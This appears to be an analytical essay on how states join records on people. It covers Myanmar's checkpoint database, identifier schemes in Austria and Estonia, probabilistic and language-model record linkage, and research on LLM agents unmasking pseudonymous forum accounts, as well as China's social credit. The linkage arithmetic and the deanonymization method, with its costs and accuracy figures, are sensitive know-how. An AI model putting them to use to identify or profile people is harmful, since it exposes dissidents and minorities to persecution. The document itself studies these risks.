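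Myanmar's junta set out to remove that protection. Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) reports that the immigration ministry began typing in paper records for a claimed 52 million citizens in 2022. One immigration officer told the magazine that staff often had to guess at the handwriting. The ministry then started scanning people's fingerprints, faces and irises and giving each person scanned a ten-digit number. The database, known as the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS), marks people who are wanted for arrest. Officials were using it at passport offices and airports by 2023, and police began searching it from tablets at road checkpoints in March 2025.

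Police in Mandalay Region used the junta's tracking system to arrest 1,657 people at checkpoints between 7 March and 21 May 2025, about 22 a day, according to local press reports cited by Frontier Myanmar. The total includes ordinary criminal suspects and alleged deserters. The reports do not give the number of political arrests or the number of arrests at the same checkpoints before the system was introduced. In May, police in Shan State arrested a student because the database listed her for financing terrorism three years earlier. She had not known she was listed. Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026) describes further arrests that the Spring Revolution Database, a project documenting the junta's crimes, attributes to the system. They include the arrest of a family in the Civil Disobedience Movement, the public employees and others who stopped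 work to protest the coup. The project puts the number of targeted people in the system at about 50,000.

Sources disagree about how much AI this involved. Campaign groups, including Human Rights Myanmar, describe face-recognition cameras whose images the military can check against national databases. But Frontier Myanmar's sources said checkpoint officials were comparing personal details with the database by hand. If they were right, a list of names and a way to search it from the roadside were enough to make the arrests of spring 2025.

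By mid-2026, major checkpoints had added AI face recognition and biometric matching to their database queries, according to disclosures from the junta's home ministry reported in EngageMedia's *Myanmar Digital Coup Quarterly* (2026), a translation of monitoring by the Myanmar Internet Project. A search by identity number can find only a traveller who hands over their own card, whereas face recognition may also catch someone carrying a cousin's card. Better AI models may therefore have become more useful once the register was in place, as one would expect if the two are complements.

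The arrests also depended on police, since a database lookup does not help a government that cannot send officers to stop people. On a bus that Frontier Myanmar describes, the policeman did not have time to look up every passenger, so he picked young men and women from regions where the resistance was strong. ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* (2026) finds that targeted arrests and abductions are most common in the cities and regions that the military tightly controls.

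Other people paid brokers with contacts in the administration to check whether they were on the wanted list. One teacher who had joined the strike paid about 16 dollars and learned that his record was clean. He could travel safely because nobody had entered his participation in the strike. These payments suggest that the database worried people, and the teacher's case shows that incomplete records also limited its effectiveness.

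The junta has since taken the tablets to people's homes. A November 2026 report in Burmese by DVB, an independent broadcaster, quotes a Yangon resident who saw soldiers, police, immigration staff and ward officials enter houses together, photograph everyone inside and compare their papers with the data on a tablet. Sources close to the administration said the teams were looking for strikers, wanted people, people with links to the resistance, and men and women liable for conscription. Searches like this require many staff for each house.

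Of the five inputs, access to data seems to best explain the change at the checkpoints in March 2025. Soldiers had been looking at identity cards there for four years, but now they could compare a card with a national list. This explanation is uncertain because conscription had begun a year earlier and the police may have been trying harder. Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar* also dates the system's deployment to March 2024, which would make the before-and-after comparison less clear.

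### Numbers and logs that limit joining

Austria tries to get the benefits of identity numbers without giving every office the same one. Each resident has a number in the central register of residents, r. A separate authority encrypts it with a secret key, k, to produce a source number, s. For each area of government, such as tax or health, a one-way function H then turns the source number and the name of the area into an identifier for that area alone:

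$$s = E_k(r), \qquad b_{\text{tax}} = H(s, \text{tax}), \qquad b_{\text{health}} = H(s, \text{health})$$

One-way means it is easy to calculate b from s but practically impossible to work back from b to s. If Ruth Keller lived in Vienna, the tax office and the health service would each have a stable identifier for her, but the two would have no visible connection, so an official who obtained both databases could not use them to join her records. When one area has a legal reason to request data from another, the authority supplies the other area's identifier in encrypted form, so the requesting office cannot read or keep it. India borrowed part of the idea in 2018, when it began giving some organisations their own token in place of the Aadhaar number.

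The protection lasts only as long as somebody trustworthy holds the key. With the key and the register of residents, a government could calculate the identifiers of all nine million people in Austria for every area of government. This would take a few hundred million calculations, which an ordinary computer could do in minutes. Austria's data protection authority originally held the key, and a federal ministry has held it since 2018. The offices also still keep names and dates of birth, which a determined government could use to match people without any number.

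Estonia made the opposite choice and gives every resident one personal code, which public bodies use throughout their records. They exchange data over X-Road, a network in service since 2001 that leaves each database with the body that runs it. When the benefit office needs someone's wage data, its server signs the request and sends it directly to the tax office's server. That server checks whether the benefit office has permission for this kind of query and, if so, returns a signed answer. Both sides keep a time-stamped record. For much of their data, residents can log in to a government portal and see which bodies have looked at it, though investigators can keep some queries hidden.

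X-Road makes it easy to join records but risky to do so secretly. A police officer who looks up a former partner leaves a log entry in two places, and the partner may find it. The logs deter misuse because a resident can complain to a regulator, court or newspaper that can act. If the government has already silenced those institutions, a resident who sees that the security police opened her tax file can do little about it.

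Neither design has faced an occupying army or a junta, so how well either would work against one is partly guesswork. Both should restrain a single official or a ministry acting alone. Against a whole government they would mainly delay abuse, because ministers would have to order several people to hand over a key, change a permission or stop keeping logs, and any of them might refuse or tell the press. This protection depends on law and on those people more than on cryptography, and a government that can dismiss all of them can remove it.

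Information that a state never collected is harder for an occupier to obtain. In the Netherlands, the population registers already recorded religion when the Germans invaded. The Germans could also seize Belgium's municipal registers, but these did not record religion, so they had to ask Jews there to declare themselves, and thousands never came forward.

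## Matching records without a shared number, and what language models change

Many record systems don't share an identity number. Ruth Keller's son's school lists her as "Keller, Ruth A." with a phone number, while her SNAP form has her full name, birth date and an old address. Record linkage means deciding whether two such records describe the same person. The most widely used method dates from 1969, when the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalised earlier work by Howard Newcombe and others, as *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) recounts.

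### The Fellegi-Sunter method

The method compares two records field by field and treats each agreement or disagreement as evidence. Every field has two probabilities. The m probability is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to one person. It is below 1 because people move and marry, and clerks mistype. The u probability is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to two different people, which is high for sex and very low for birth date. An agreement has the weight

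$$w = \log_2\frac{m}{u}$$

and a disagreement has the weight log<sub>2</sub>((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. A program adds up the weights for all the fields, and each extra point doubles the odds that the records match. *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020) gives a blank field a weight of zero, on the assumption that blanks are equally common among true and false matches.

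Suppose an official has Keller's tax record and wants to find her in a register of 250 million people, where she appears once. Before the official compares any records, the odds that a given one is hers are 1 to 250 million.

| Field that agrees | m | u | m/u | Weight | Odds of a match so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common surname | 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9.8 | 1 to 278,000 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 1 in 25,000 | 24,250 | 14.6 | 0.09 to 1 |
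| Last four digits of identity number | 0.98 | 1 in 10,000 | 9,800 | 13.3 | 856 to 1 |

A record that matches Keller's surname and birth date has only an 8 per cent chance of being hers. In a register of 250 million people, about ten strangers will share both with her (250 million × 1/1,000 × 1/25,000), and her own record will agree on both only 87 per cent of the time. Also matching the last four digits of her Social Security number cuts the expected number of strangers from about ten to about 0.001. SAVE, the federal citizenship check, can search on those four digits together with a name and birth date.

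The same arithmetic makes people who change their names harder to match. If Keller married and changed her surname after filing the tax return, the surnames would disagree, and their weight would be −3.3 instead of 9.8. Even if the birth date and four digits agreed, the odds of a match would fall back to about 1 to 10. A first name or an old address would probably be enough to decide the match, if both offices had recorded it.

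An office also has to decide how much weight is enough to link two records. Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds. The program links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and leaves the rest undecided, usually for a clerk to review. *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) explains that they proved this rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided for any chosen rates of false links and missed links. Choosing those rates is a policy decision. A benefit office worried about cutting off the wrong person will set the upper threshold high, while a police force looking for leads may set it low and accept more false links.

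### How often name and birth date mislead

Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, estimated how many Americans voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. From a national file of votes, they dropped records with doubtful birth dates, including those of the improbable 14 per cent of voters listed as born on the first of a month. Among the remaining 104 million records, 763,133 pairs shared a first name, surname and date of birth. They then calculated how many pairs would match by chance, allowing for the popularity of each name in each year. They estimated that all but about 21,700 of the pairs were chance matches, so roughly 34 in every 35 pairs were two different people.

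So many coincidences occur because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of records. A file of 104 million records contains about 5.4 quadrillion pairs. A coincidence that affects one pair in seven billion will occur about three-quarters of a million times among them.

Even the estimate of 21,700 may be too high. If an official marks the wrong line in a poll book, a voter who moved away years ago can appear to have voted in two states. Goel and colleagues calculated that a clerical error rate of 1.3 per cent would explain nearly all the apparent double votes, and they found a rate of about 1 per cent in an audit of Philadelphia's records.

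They also tested their estimate on data from the Interstate Crosscheck Program, in which states compared their voter rolls. Before the 2012 election, the programme gave Iowa about 100,000 pairs of registrations that matched on name and birth date. For 34,900 of those pairs, both states knew the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number. The digits agreed in 74 per cent of them, so most of these pairs were one person registered in two states. But among the pairs in which both registrations had been used to vote, the digits agreed in 7 and differed in 1,476.

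Matches on the same three fields were thus right about three times in four for duplicate registrations and about once in 200 for double votes. The rates differ because people often leave an old registration behind when they move but hardly ever vote twice. An official who has found these matches fairly reliable for cleaning a voter roll will almost always be wrong if they use them to accuse people of fraud.

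Even a correct match can lead to the wrong action. Indiana told local registrars to cancel the older of two matching registrations. Goel and colleagues found that this rule could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented, partly because the older registration was sometimes the one the voter was using.

Their study also exposes a weakness in adding up weights, which assumes that agreement on one field does not make agreement on another more likely. Women called June are more likely than others to have been born in June, and many Josefinas were born on 19 March, their name day. Two different people who share such a name will therefore share a birthday more often than the weights imply.

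### Blocking

Comparing every record in one file of 250 million with every record in another of the same size would take 62.5 quadrillion comparisons. Programs avoid most of this work by blocking, which means comparing only records that have the same value in some field. If the field is birth date, each of the 25,000 dates has about 10,000 people in each file, which leaves 2.5 trillion comparisons. A hundred processors, each making a million comparisons a second, would finish in about seven hours.

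But the program never compares two records of the same person if one has the wrong birth date. With an m probability of 0.97, that would lose 3 per cent of true matches, or 7.5 million people. A further pass that blocks on surname and postcode would recover most of them. If that pass missed a fifth of people, and the errors were independent, 1.5 million people would remain unmatched.

A government with two reasonably clean national files could therefore link most of their records on ordinary hardware well before language models existed. The lack of a common identifier only made the linking slower and less accurate.

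### Language models and messy records

Older programs compare names mainly by spelling. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, gives the example of "Robert" and "Roberta", which score 0.97 out of 1 on a common measure of similarity although they are probably two people. "Robert" and "Bob" score 0.50, although they may be the same person. Language models can often recognise nicknames, abbreviations and translated names because their training text contains many examples of them.

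The main designs differ in how much computation they need for each pair of records. According to *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026), a bi-encoder turns each record separately into a list of numbers, which can be stored and reused. A cross-encoder reads two records together and scores them, so every pair needs a new calculation. A generative model also reads both records but writes its decision as text.

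Dasanaike's program, EnsembleLink, uses the design that needs less computation to find candidates and one that needs more to help choose among them. For each record, it picks up to 60 candidates, half by similar meaning and half by similar strings of letters. Four scoring methods then rank the candidates. The program gives more weight to methods that usually agree with the others, so it needs no examples of correct matches.

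The language models added little on clean records. In one test, each program had to search a file of one million voters for North Carolina voters who had changed address, using only a name and a birth year. EnsembleLink did about as well as fastLink and Splink, two free programs based on the Fellegi-Sunter method, and all three linked nearly every voter correctly. When Dasanaike removed the true match for one voter in five and gave each program a cut-off that needed no examples, the two older programs did better than EnsembleLink.

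They did much worse on messy records. They found few of the correct matches when one record gave a name in English and the other gave it in a script such as Arabic, Chinese or Russian, while EnsembleLink found many. They also failed when the first name and surname were swapped or when one field contained the whole name. The difference between the methods disappeared as the records gained more fields.

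The newer programs also help when tables have different columns. EnsembleLink writes each record as a line of text with a label before each value, so "title" in one table can match "model number" and "brand" in another. Dasanaike compared it with fuzzylink, a program Joseph Ornstein published in 2025 that uses a commercial language model to label example pairs. Both outperformed the older programs on product tables. They could also match summaries of congressional bills to the bills themselves, while the older programs found almost no matches. These tests did not involve files on people, but a caseworker's note and a police report about one household differ in a similar way. Chinese police have begun to use language models on their own records.

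States with poor records therefore have the most to gain from better language models. A country with one alphabet and standard forms can manage with matching methods from 1969. A better model would help more in India, where officials write the same name in several scripts, or in Myanmar, where immigration staff had to guess at handwriting.

A language model cannot help much if the two records contain too little information. It cannot tell apart two Michael Smiths with the same birth date any better than a clerk can. In about 65 per cent of Iowa's pairs, at least one state lacked the last four digits, and a language model could not have supplied them.

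### The cost for a national file

The price of this work has fallen quickly. Roodman and Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. By mid-2026, a model that scored 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 0.04 cents per question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had estimated a smaller annual fall, of five- to tenfold.

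Comparing two short records should take less reasoning than a hard science question, so four hundredths of a cent is a cautious price for one comparison. If a program finds five possible matches for each of 250 million people, a model makes 1.25 billion comparisons, which costs about $500,000. If ordinary software has settled 95 per cent of the records, the model examines only the remaining 12.5 million people, which costs about $25,000. A clerk who spent two minutes on each of those people would need about 230 years of full-time work.

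Blocking, or something like it, is still necessary because asking the model about all 62.5 quadrillion pairs would cost $25 trillion. The estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining the files, cleaning them and dealing with mistakes. If one match in a thousand were wrong, 250,000 people would have somebody else's record in their file.

### Identifying anonymous accounts

People who post under a pseudonym deliberately leave out the fields that record linkage relies on. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify them anyway. The researchers chose users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they could verify because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They then removed the names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts.

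In one test, an AI agent received a summary of each account and searched the web for its owner. It correctly identified 226 of 338 people (67 per cent), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for the rest, so 90 per cent of its answers were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so a government could try to unmask 100,000 protest accounts for $100,000 to $400,000. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues, and that the models mainly reduce the cost of finding them.

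The agent also tried to identify scientists from interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. It appeared to name 9 of 33 correctly and 2 wrongly, although the researchers had to judge these matches themselves.

A larger test worked in the other direction, starting with the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people and searching about 89,000 forum accounts for theirs. A language model summarised what each account disclosed about its owner, such as jobs, schools and interests. The program converted the summaries into numbers and picked the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile. One model chose the most likely match, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. The program named a match only if the score was above a threshold.

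With a threshold strict enough for 99 per cent precision, the program found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. Without the two models that compared candidates, it found 4.4 per cent. An earlier method, which other researchers had used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1 per cent.

Recall depended heavily on how much people had written. Lermen and colleagues also split each Reddit user's posts about films into two artificial accounts and tried to match the accounts using only the films discussed. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both accounts and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

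The people in the Hacker News tests had publicly linked their accounts and so were not trying very hard to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that real recall is probably lower, but they expect the rate of wrong answers to stay about the same. This is less certain when most of the accounts have no match in the database. Let π be the share of accounts whose owner is in the database. Of those accounts, the program matches a share T to the right person and a share F to the wrong one. N is the share of the other accounts for which it names somebody anyway. Then

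$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi F + (1-\pi)N}$$

Lermen and colleagues report, based on tests on Reddit accounts, recall of at least 9 per cent at 90 per cent precision even if only one account in 10,000 has a match. This requires the program to give a false match for no more than about one in a million accounts without a match. But they tested only 5,000 such accounts. Even if the program made no mistakes on those, its false match rate could still be as high as six in 10,000, which would put precision below 2 per cent. Their finding for such rare matches is therefore mostly extrapolation.

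A government with a complete population register would have an advantage over the researchers' hypothetical attacker, because nearly every account holder in the country would be in its database. But the larger pool would make each search harder. Lermen and colleagues project recall of about 27 per cent at 90 per cent precision with 100 million candidates, though the largest pool they tested had 89,000. Forum users write about their jobs, studies and towns, so the government would also need to link the register to employment, education and address records. Better models make joined records more valuable for this purpose. If the government has power over the forum's operator, it can instead order the operator to hand over the user's email address.

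### Buying records that somebody else has joined

A state that cannot combine its own records can buy commercial ones. Many phone apps send the phone's location and an identifier for the phone to advertising companies, and data brokers collect and sell these reports. The reports need not include a name, but the place where a phone spends most nights is usually its owner's home, and the voter roll or a property register shows who lives there. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four points of place and time were enough to single out 95 per cent of people in a mobile phone dataset.

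An official who bought such data could track Ruth Keller's phone to the clinic on Thursday afternoons without asking Medicaid for records. The data might also show whether Daniel Marsh sleeps at her address, which the official could not determine from the six government files. The broker has already collected the records and put them in one format, so the official avoids both the incompatible systems and the agency that might have refused.

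Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in February 2026 that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He argued that powerful AI could assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

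Commercial data misses people who leave their phones at home and may confuse members of the same household. It is also less useful for punishing people. An official who knows where Keller goes on Thursdays still cannot stop her food benefit, because only the SNAP office can do that.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Amodei's statement was part of a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic already supplied Claude for intelligence analysis and military planning, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from a later court opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.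 In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms, and the company refused.

Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. But Amodei objected that some domestic surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do, so a contract allowing every lawful use would allow that surveillance too. Amodei added that, as far as the company knew, its two exceptions had not delayed the armed forces' use of Claude.

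Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, wrote that the department was asking only to use the model "for all lawful purposes". According to Zeale, a news site, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that mass domestic surveillance is already unlawful, so the department would never engage in it. Officials also objected to depending on a supplier that might restrict its product. A federal appeals court later ruled that the department had enough evidence for this concern, given the limits built into Claude and the contract dispute, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

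Michael is right that the law forbids "mass surveillance" if the term means tapping Americans' phones without a warrant. But a promise to obey the law does not rule out buying their location records in bulk, which the term could also cover. There is also a reasonable case against letting a company decide, since voters can remove a government but not a software supplier. Anthropic would presumably reply that it was declining to sell a service, not making policy. Neither side's statements show that the department had used Claude to watch Americans or planned to do so.

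After the talks failed, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported, and in March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a California judge called the declaration "unlawful retaliation" in August. But in September the appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel order by two votes to one. According to ABC News, the dissenting judge argued that a supplier does not become a supply chain risk under the law by enforcing its restrictions openly and honestly. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will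 probably rehear the case.

Anthropic was another party that could refuse, like the tax office that declines to share a file. Its refusal is a weaker check, because a government can switch to another model but cannot get the same tax returns elsewhere. Amodei offered to help the department move to a different supplier. A government may not need a supplier's consent to match records, since EnsembleLink uses models that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

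### What a better model cannot supply

Once a government has two files, a capable language model is now a good substitute for a common identifier. It can match records with different spellings, scripts and columns for less than the salaries of a small office's staff. It works poorly when the records have too few facts in common, and it adds little to older software when the files are clean. A government held back only by incompatible databases can therefore solve much of its problem with language models.

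A government that cannot get the files must rely on what it can infer from other data. A model might infer from Keller's movements that she sees a therapist, but not what the therapist wrote down. It might estimate her income from her job and neighbourhood, but the SNAP office would need her actual wages to show that she had broken a rule. Bought data and public posts reduce the need for closed records when the aim is to find people or learn whom they meet, but help less when the aim is to prove something about a person's taxes, health or benefits.

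Facts that nobody recorded are a partial exception, because a model can sometimes guess them. Belgium's municipal registers gave Jews some protection in 1940 because they had no column for religion. A government with a similar register could now use a model to guess each person's religion from their name. Dasanaike tested this on Lebanese voters from the country's seven largest religious sects. Without training on Lebanese records, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash named the right sect for 66.5 per cent of them. It was right for 97 per cent of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34 per cent of Greek Catholics. Among 131 Indian legislators elected to reserved seats, it distinguished members of Scheduled Castes from members of Scheduled Tribes 99 per cent of the time.

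The accuracy of such guesses depends more on local naming customs than on the model. Armenian surnames are distinctive, whereas several Lebanese sects have come to use similar names. Dasanaike attributes the errors among these sects to the limited information in a name, so a better model would not remove them. A government that acted on the guesses would miss many of the people it was targeting and penalise many others by mistake, unless it sent officials to check.

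## Why Chinese agencies withhold data, and what became of social credit

Chinese governments have been trying since the 1990s, with little success, to get their departments to share information. Officials call the resulting separate stores of records "information islands" or "data islands". These islands persist even though China appears to have removed most of the obstacles that keep a government's records apart. Every citizen has an identity number, one party controls all the ministries, and courts seldom stop officials from exchanging files.

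### Why offices keep records to themselves

*The big data bureau*, a chapter Lin and Wang wrote with Wen-Hsuan Tsai (2026), traces these data islands to the structure of the Chinese state. Most offices answer both to a higher office in the same line of work and to the government of their own city or province. A city court that takes orders from higher courts may not want to give records to the city government, and a city civil affairs department that takes orders from the mayor may not want to give them to its provincial counterpart. As a result, the environmental bureau can fine a factory while the market supervision bureau in the same city rates it "excellent".

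In June 2025 the Ministry of Justice described agencies as unwilling, afraid or unable to share data, according to China Brief's *New Rules Advance Data-Based Governance System*. The unwillingness probably has a lot to do with status and money. An office with the only copy of a record has something that other offices must ask for, and running its own computer system gives it a reason to request a budget. Cleaning records for others to use also takes staff time and brings nothing in return.

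Chinese agencies withhold data because they fear blame. If a tax bureau gives a file to a housing bureau and somebody there leaks it, superiors may ask why the tax bureau shared it. They are much less likely to punish the tax bureau for withholding the file, even if the housing bureau then fails to catch a cheat.

Some offices cannot share their data. Chen Lei, who gathers data for Shandong province, told the newspaper People's Daily about going from department to department with a list of records to request. Many departments replied that their records were on paper and that someone would have to type them in, according to the business magazine The Wire China (2023). A language model could now do much of that typing cheaply, but an unwilling department could still withhold its records.

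Data that officials do share may be false or padded. Superiors judge local officials partly by figures that those officials supply, so officials can find it easier to alter the figures than to improve what they measure. China's central government scores its cities every month on how well they run social credit, its collection of compliance records, blacklists and local scoring schemes. *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* (Chen and Grossklags, 2025) reports that 28 of the 100 points are for collecting credit data and keeping it accurate and secure. A city that falsifies its material loses many points, which suggests that the central government expects some cities to try.

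A city can also inflate its totals without forging anything. *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (2022), a report by the German research institute MERICS, found that many model cities claimed to have collected more than a billion pieces of information. Much of it was of poor quality or had nothing to do with credit, and even these cities produced at most one or two real credit records per resident. A city of ten million people that reported a billion records would therefore have at most 20 million real credit records, or 2 per cent, and adding the rest to a shared database would not make it more useful.

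### Platforms for joining a city's records

Chen and Greitens found that local governments have adopted technology to connect these islands of data. They argue that legibility depends on integrating information as well as collecting it, because a local government may be unable to use information its own bureaus already hold.

*The big data bureau* shows how such integration works, drawing on interviews with 14 officials in Hangzhou, Fuzhou, Wuxi and Quanzhou between September 2020 and January 2021. Each city had set up a big data bureau to run a main platform, to which every department must upload its records. A department with a particular task, such as checking companies that want loans, sets up a smaller platform and asks to download the records it needs. Any new data it collects goes back to the main platform. By October 2018, 79 of China's larger cities had such a bureau.

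Hangzhou used its platform to speed up business subsidies during the pandemic. Companies had previously needed weeks or months to gather documents and get several offices to check them. The new website checked the city's records within minutes and then sent the money. By July 2020, four months after its launch, the site listed 152 subsidy schemes and had paid out 2.1 billion yuan. The records already existed and the eligibility rules were fairly simple, so the improvement came mainly from joining the records, as one would expect from Chen and Greitens's argument.

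Subsidies are an easy test, however. Companies want the money and officials want to be seen handing it out, so nobody has much reason to withhold data. The researchers also relied heavily on officials from the bureaus and commissions that ran these systems, who had an interest in describing the systems as a success.

The design also shifts the power to refuse a request from individual bureaus to the city's leaders. A department needs the leaders' approval to download records from the main platform, but it no longer needs the consent of the bureau that collected them. This is a local example of how joining records can concentrate power, whether or not the leaders use them for surveillance.

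### From business credit to blacklists

Social credit began as an attempt to deal with dishonest companies. In 1999 Huang Wenyun, a toy seller who was losing business to counterfeiters, wrote to Premier Zhu Rongji to propose a national credit system. Zhu approved, and Huang paid 300,000 yuan towards a research group that studied American credit laws. The planners changed "national" to "social" in 2002 to indicate that society, not the government, would build the system, according to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*

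The central bank opened a credit reference centre in 2006, but wider plans moved slowly until 2014. That year the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an outline for building a social credit system by 2020. It covered honesty in business, government, the courts and society, and left local governments to work out most of the details. By 2019, 46 central agencies were involved, up from 15 in 2007. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, attributes the differences among the local systems that followed to competing bureaucratic interests and to relations between central and local government.

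The best-known part of social credit is a blacklist that the Supreme People's Court started in 2013 for people who can pay a court-ordered debt but refuse. Among other restrictions, they may not fly, buy property or send their children to private schools. The court had listed nearly 13 million people by the end of 2018, and The China Story gives a more recent figure of about nine million people on the list. Some of the debts were small, and one debtor was banned from leaving the country over less than 600 yuan.

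Regulators keep their own blacklists for offences such as selling unsafe food, dumping pollutants or making substandard medicine. Before social credit, a company that one office had punished could often carry on elsewhere unaffected. Under what officials call joint punishment, each agency is supposed to share its list so that the others can add penalties. A company banned by the food regulator might then also lose a government subsidy or a chance to bid for a contract.

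Joint punishment requires the lists to reach the other agencies. In 2015 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning ministry, began filling a National Credit Information Sharing Platform with records from dozens of agencies. The government also gave every company and organisation a standard number, as individuals already had, which made the records easy to match. But MERICS reports that only 10 to 25 per cent of the records on various sector blacklists were effectively shared with the central databases. At those rates, an agency that relied on the central databases would miss at least three in four offenders on a list.

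The blacklists affected a small part of the population. MERICS counted just over 700,000 people and companies on the blacklists of 28 model cities, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the cities' combined population. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the entries were for refusing to obey a court judgment.

### The national score that never existed

The original plan for social credit did not include an all-encompassing score, and the Chinese government has never introduced one. MERICS describes most of the work as building files on whether people and companies obey the law, with much of the information in spreadsheets. Many people outside China nevertheless came to believe that the government gives every citizen a single score based on constant surveillance. Mike Pence, then the US vice president, called social credit "an Orwellian system" in a 2018 speech.

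Part of the confusion came from Sesame Credit, a private score that an affiliate of the shopping company Alibaba launched in 2015. It used people's shopping habits and their friends' scores. The central bank refused it a credit licence in 2017, and it continues as a voluntary scheme with few uses. The rest came from a few cities that did score their residents.

Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas (2024) studied one of these city schemes. SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a Stanford University research brief, summarises their study. Liu and Rona-Tas call the city "Meritown" to keep it anonymous. It has about a million people, and its scheme tracked a wider range of behaviour than any other city's in China. They analysed the scheme's 2019 rules, read 45 other policy documents and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials.

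Each adult in Meritown started with 1,000 points, which put them in level A on an eight-level scale from AAA to D. The city had 124 rules for adding points and 265 for taking them away.

| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
| Helping with disease control in the pandemic | +100 |
| 300 hours of volunteering | +50 |
| Failing to wear a mask in the pandemic | −10 |
| Working as a private tutor while teaching at a state school | −20 |
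| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| A drunk-driving conviction | An AAA resident falls to level B |

A resident could make up for abusing a relative by volunteering for 300 hours. People at the top level got benefits such as cheaper heating, while those at the bottom faced police monitoring.

About two-thirds of the offences were already illegal or against regulations. But a quarter of the 71 most severe offences were political, and two-thirds of the political offences involved petitioning, or taking a complaint to the government. Petitioning is lawful, but local officials dislike it because it draws attention to their failures. The scheme gave them a way to penalise people for it without going to court.

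Rural residents did worse under the rules, with 28 per cent of the penalties and 6 per cent of the reward opportunities, compared with 12 per cent and 48 per cent for urban residents. Government employees could earn points in more ways than other people, but also lost them for playing cards at work or being rude to the public. They had to earn extra points every year to remain eligible for promotion, which gave city leaders a hold over their own staff as well as residents.

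Meritown did not need advanced AI to do this, because a clerk with the list of rules could have worked out a resident's score by hand. The traffic police, banks and other bodies supplied records, and village and neighbourhood staff reported everyday behaviour, such as how people disposed of their rubbish.

### How common the city schemes were

Meritown was unusual in scoring its residents. Fewer than one in ten Chinese cities did so, by either of two counts. The Stanford brief counts 19 cities with their own scoring systems out of about 330. Chen and Grossklags found 56 systems, 55 in cities and one covering the province of Hainan. Their count is higher at least partly because it includes some schemes with no clear scoring method, as well as county-level cities, which bring the number of cities in China to nearly 700.

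The rules varied widely between cities. In Changde, residents earned 20 points for donating to charity and lost 30 for smoking where it was banned. Yiwu gave no points for donations below 3,000 yuan, two for donations of up to 10,000 and three for anything larger, which favoured people with money to give. Hangzhou did not disclose how it calculated its score. In 2022, ten cities agreed to work towards recognising one another's scores, so that a resident with a high score in one could get benefits in the others.

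Most schemes offered rewards, with little mention of penalties. A high score might let someone borrow library books without a deposit, park more cheaply or see a doctor before paying. MERICS compares such schemes to airline loyalty programmes. Few people joined the early schemes, and only about 5 per cent of people in Xiamen and 1.5 per cent in Wuhu had activated an account. In Hangzhou, 15 per cent of people had done so at first, and the scheme had more than five million registered users by 2024.

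There is little evidence about how the schemes affected people's behaviour. Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, examined 62 pilot projects and found that by 2022 only half were advanced enough to cover people as well as businesses. Most people in her surveys did not know that the systems existed, so the scores could hardly have changed their behaviour. In 2024, German journalists visited Rongcheng, the Shandong city that had become famous for scoring its residents, and found that nobody cared about collecting points any more.

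The people most aware of a voluntary scheme are those who chose to join it, and they may have been law-abiding already. A fair test would compare similar people with and without a score, which none of this research does. Chen and Grossklags suggest that some cities may keep their rules vague so that people behave more carefully in general, but they could not check this because they studied published documents and websites rather than residents.

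Regulators seem to have learned little from companies' scores. In Zhejiang, a province with one of the most advanced systems, 90 per cent of 531 listed companies were rated good or excellent and only six were rated poor. Kostka points out that the scores mostly repeated what officials already knew about which companies paid taxes and followed regulations.

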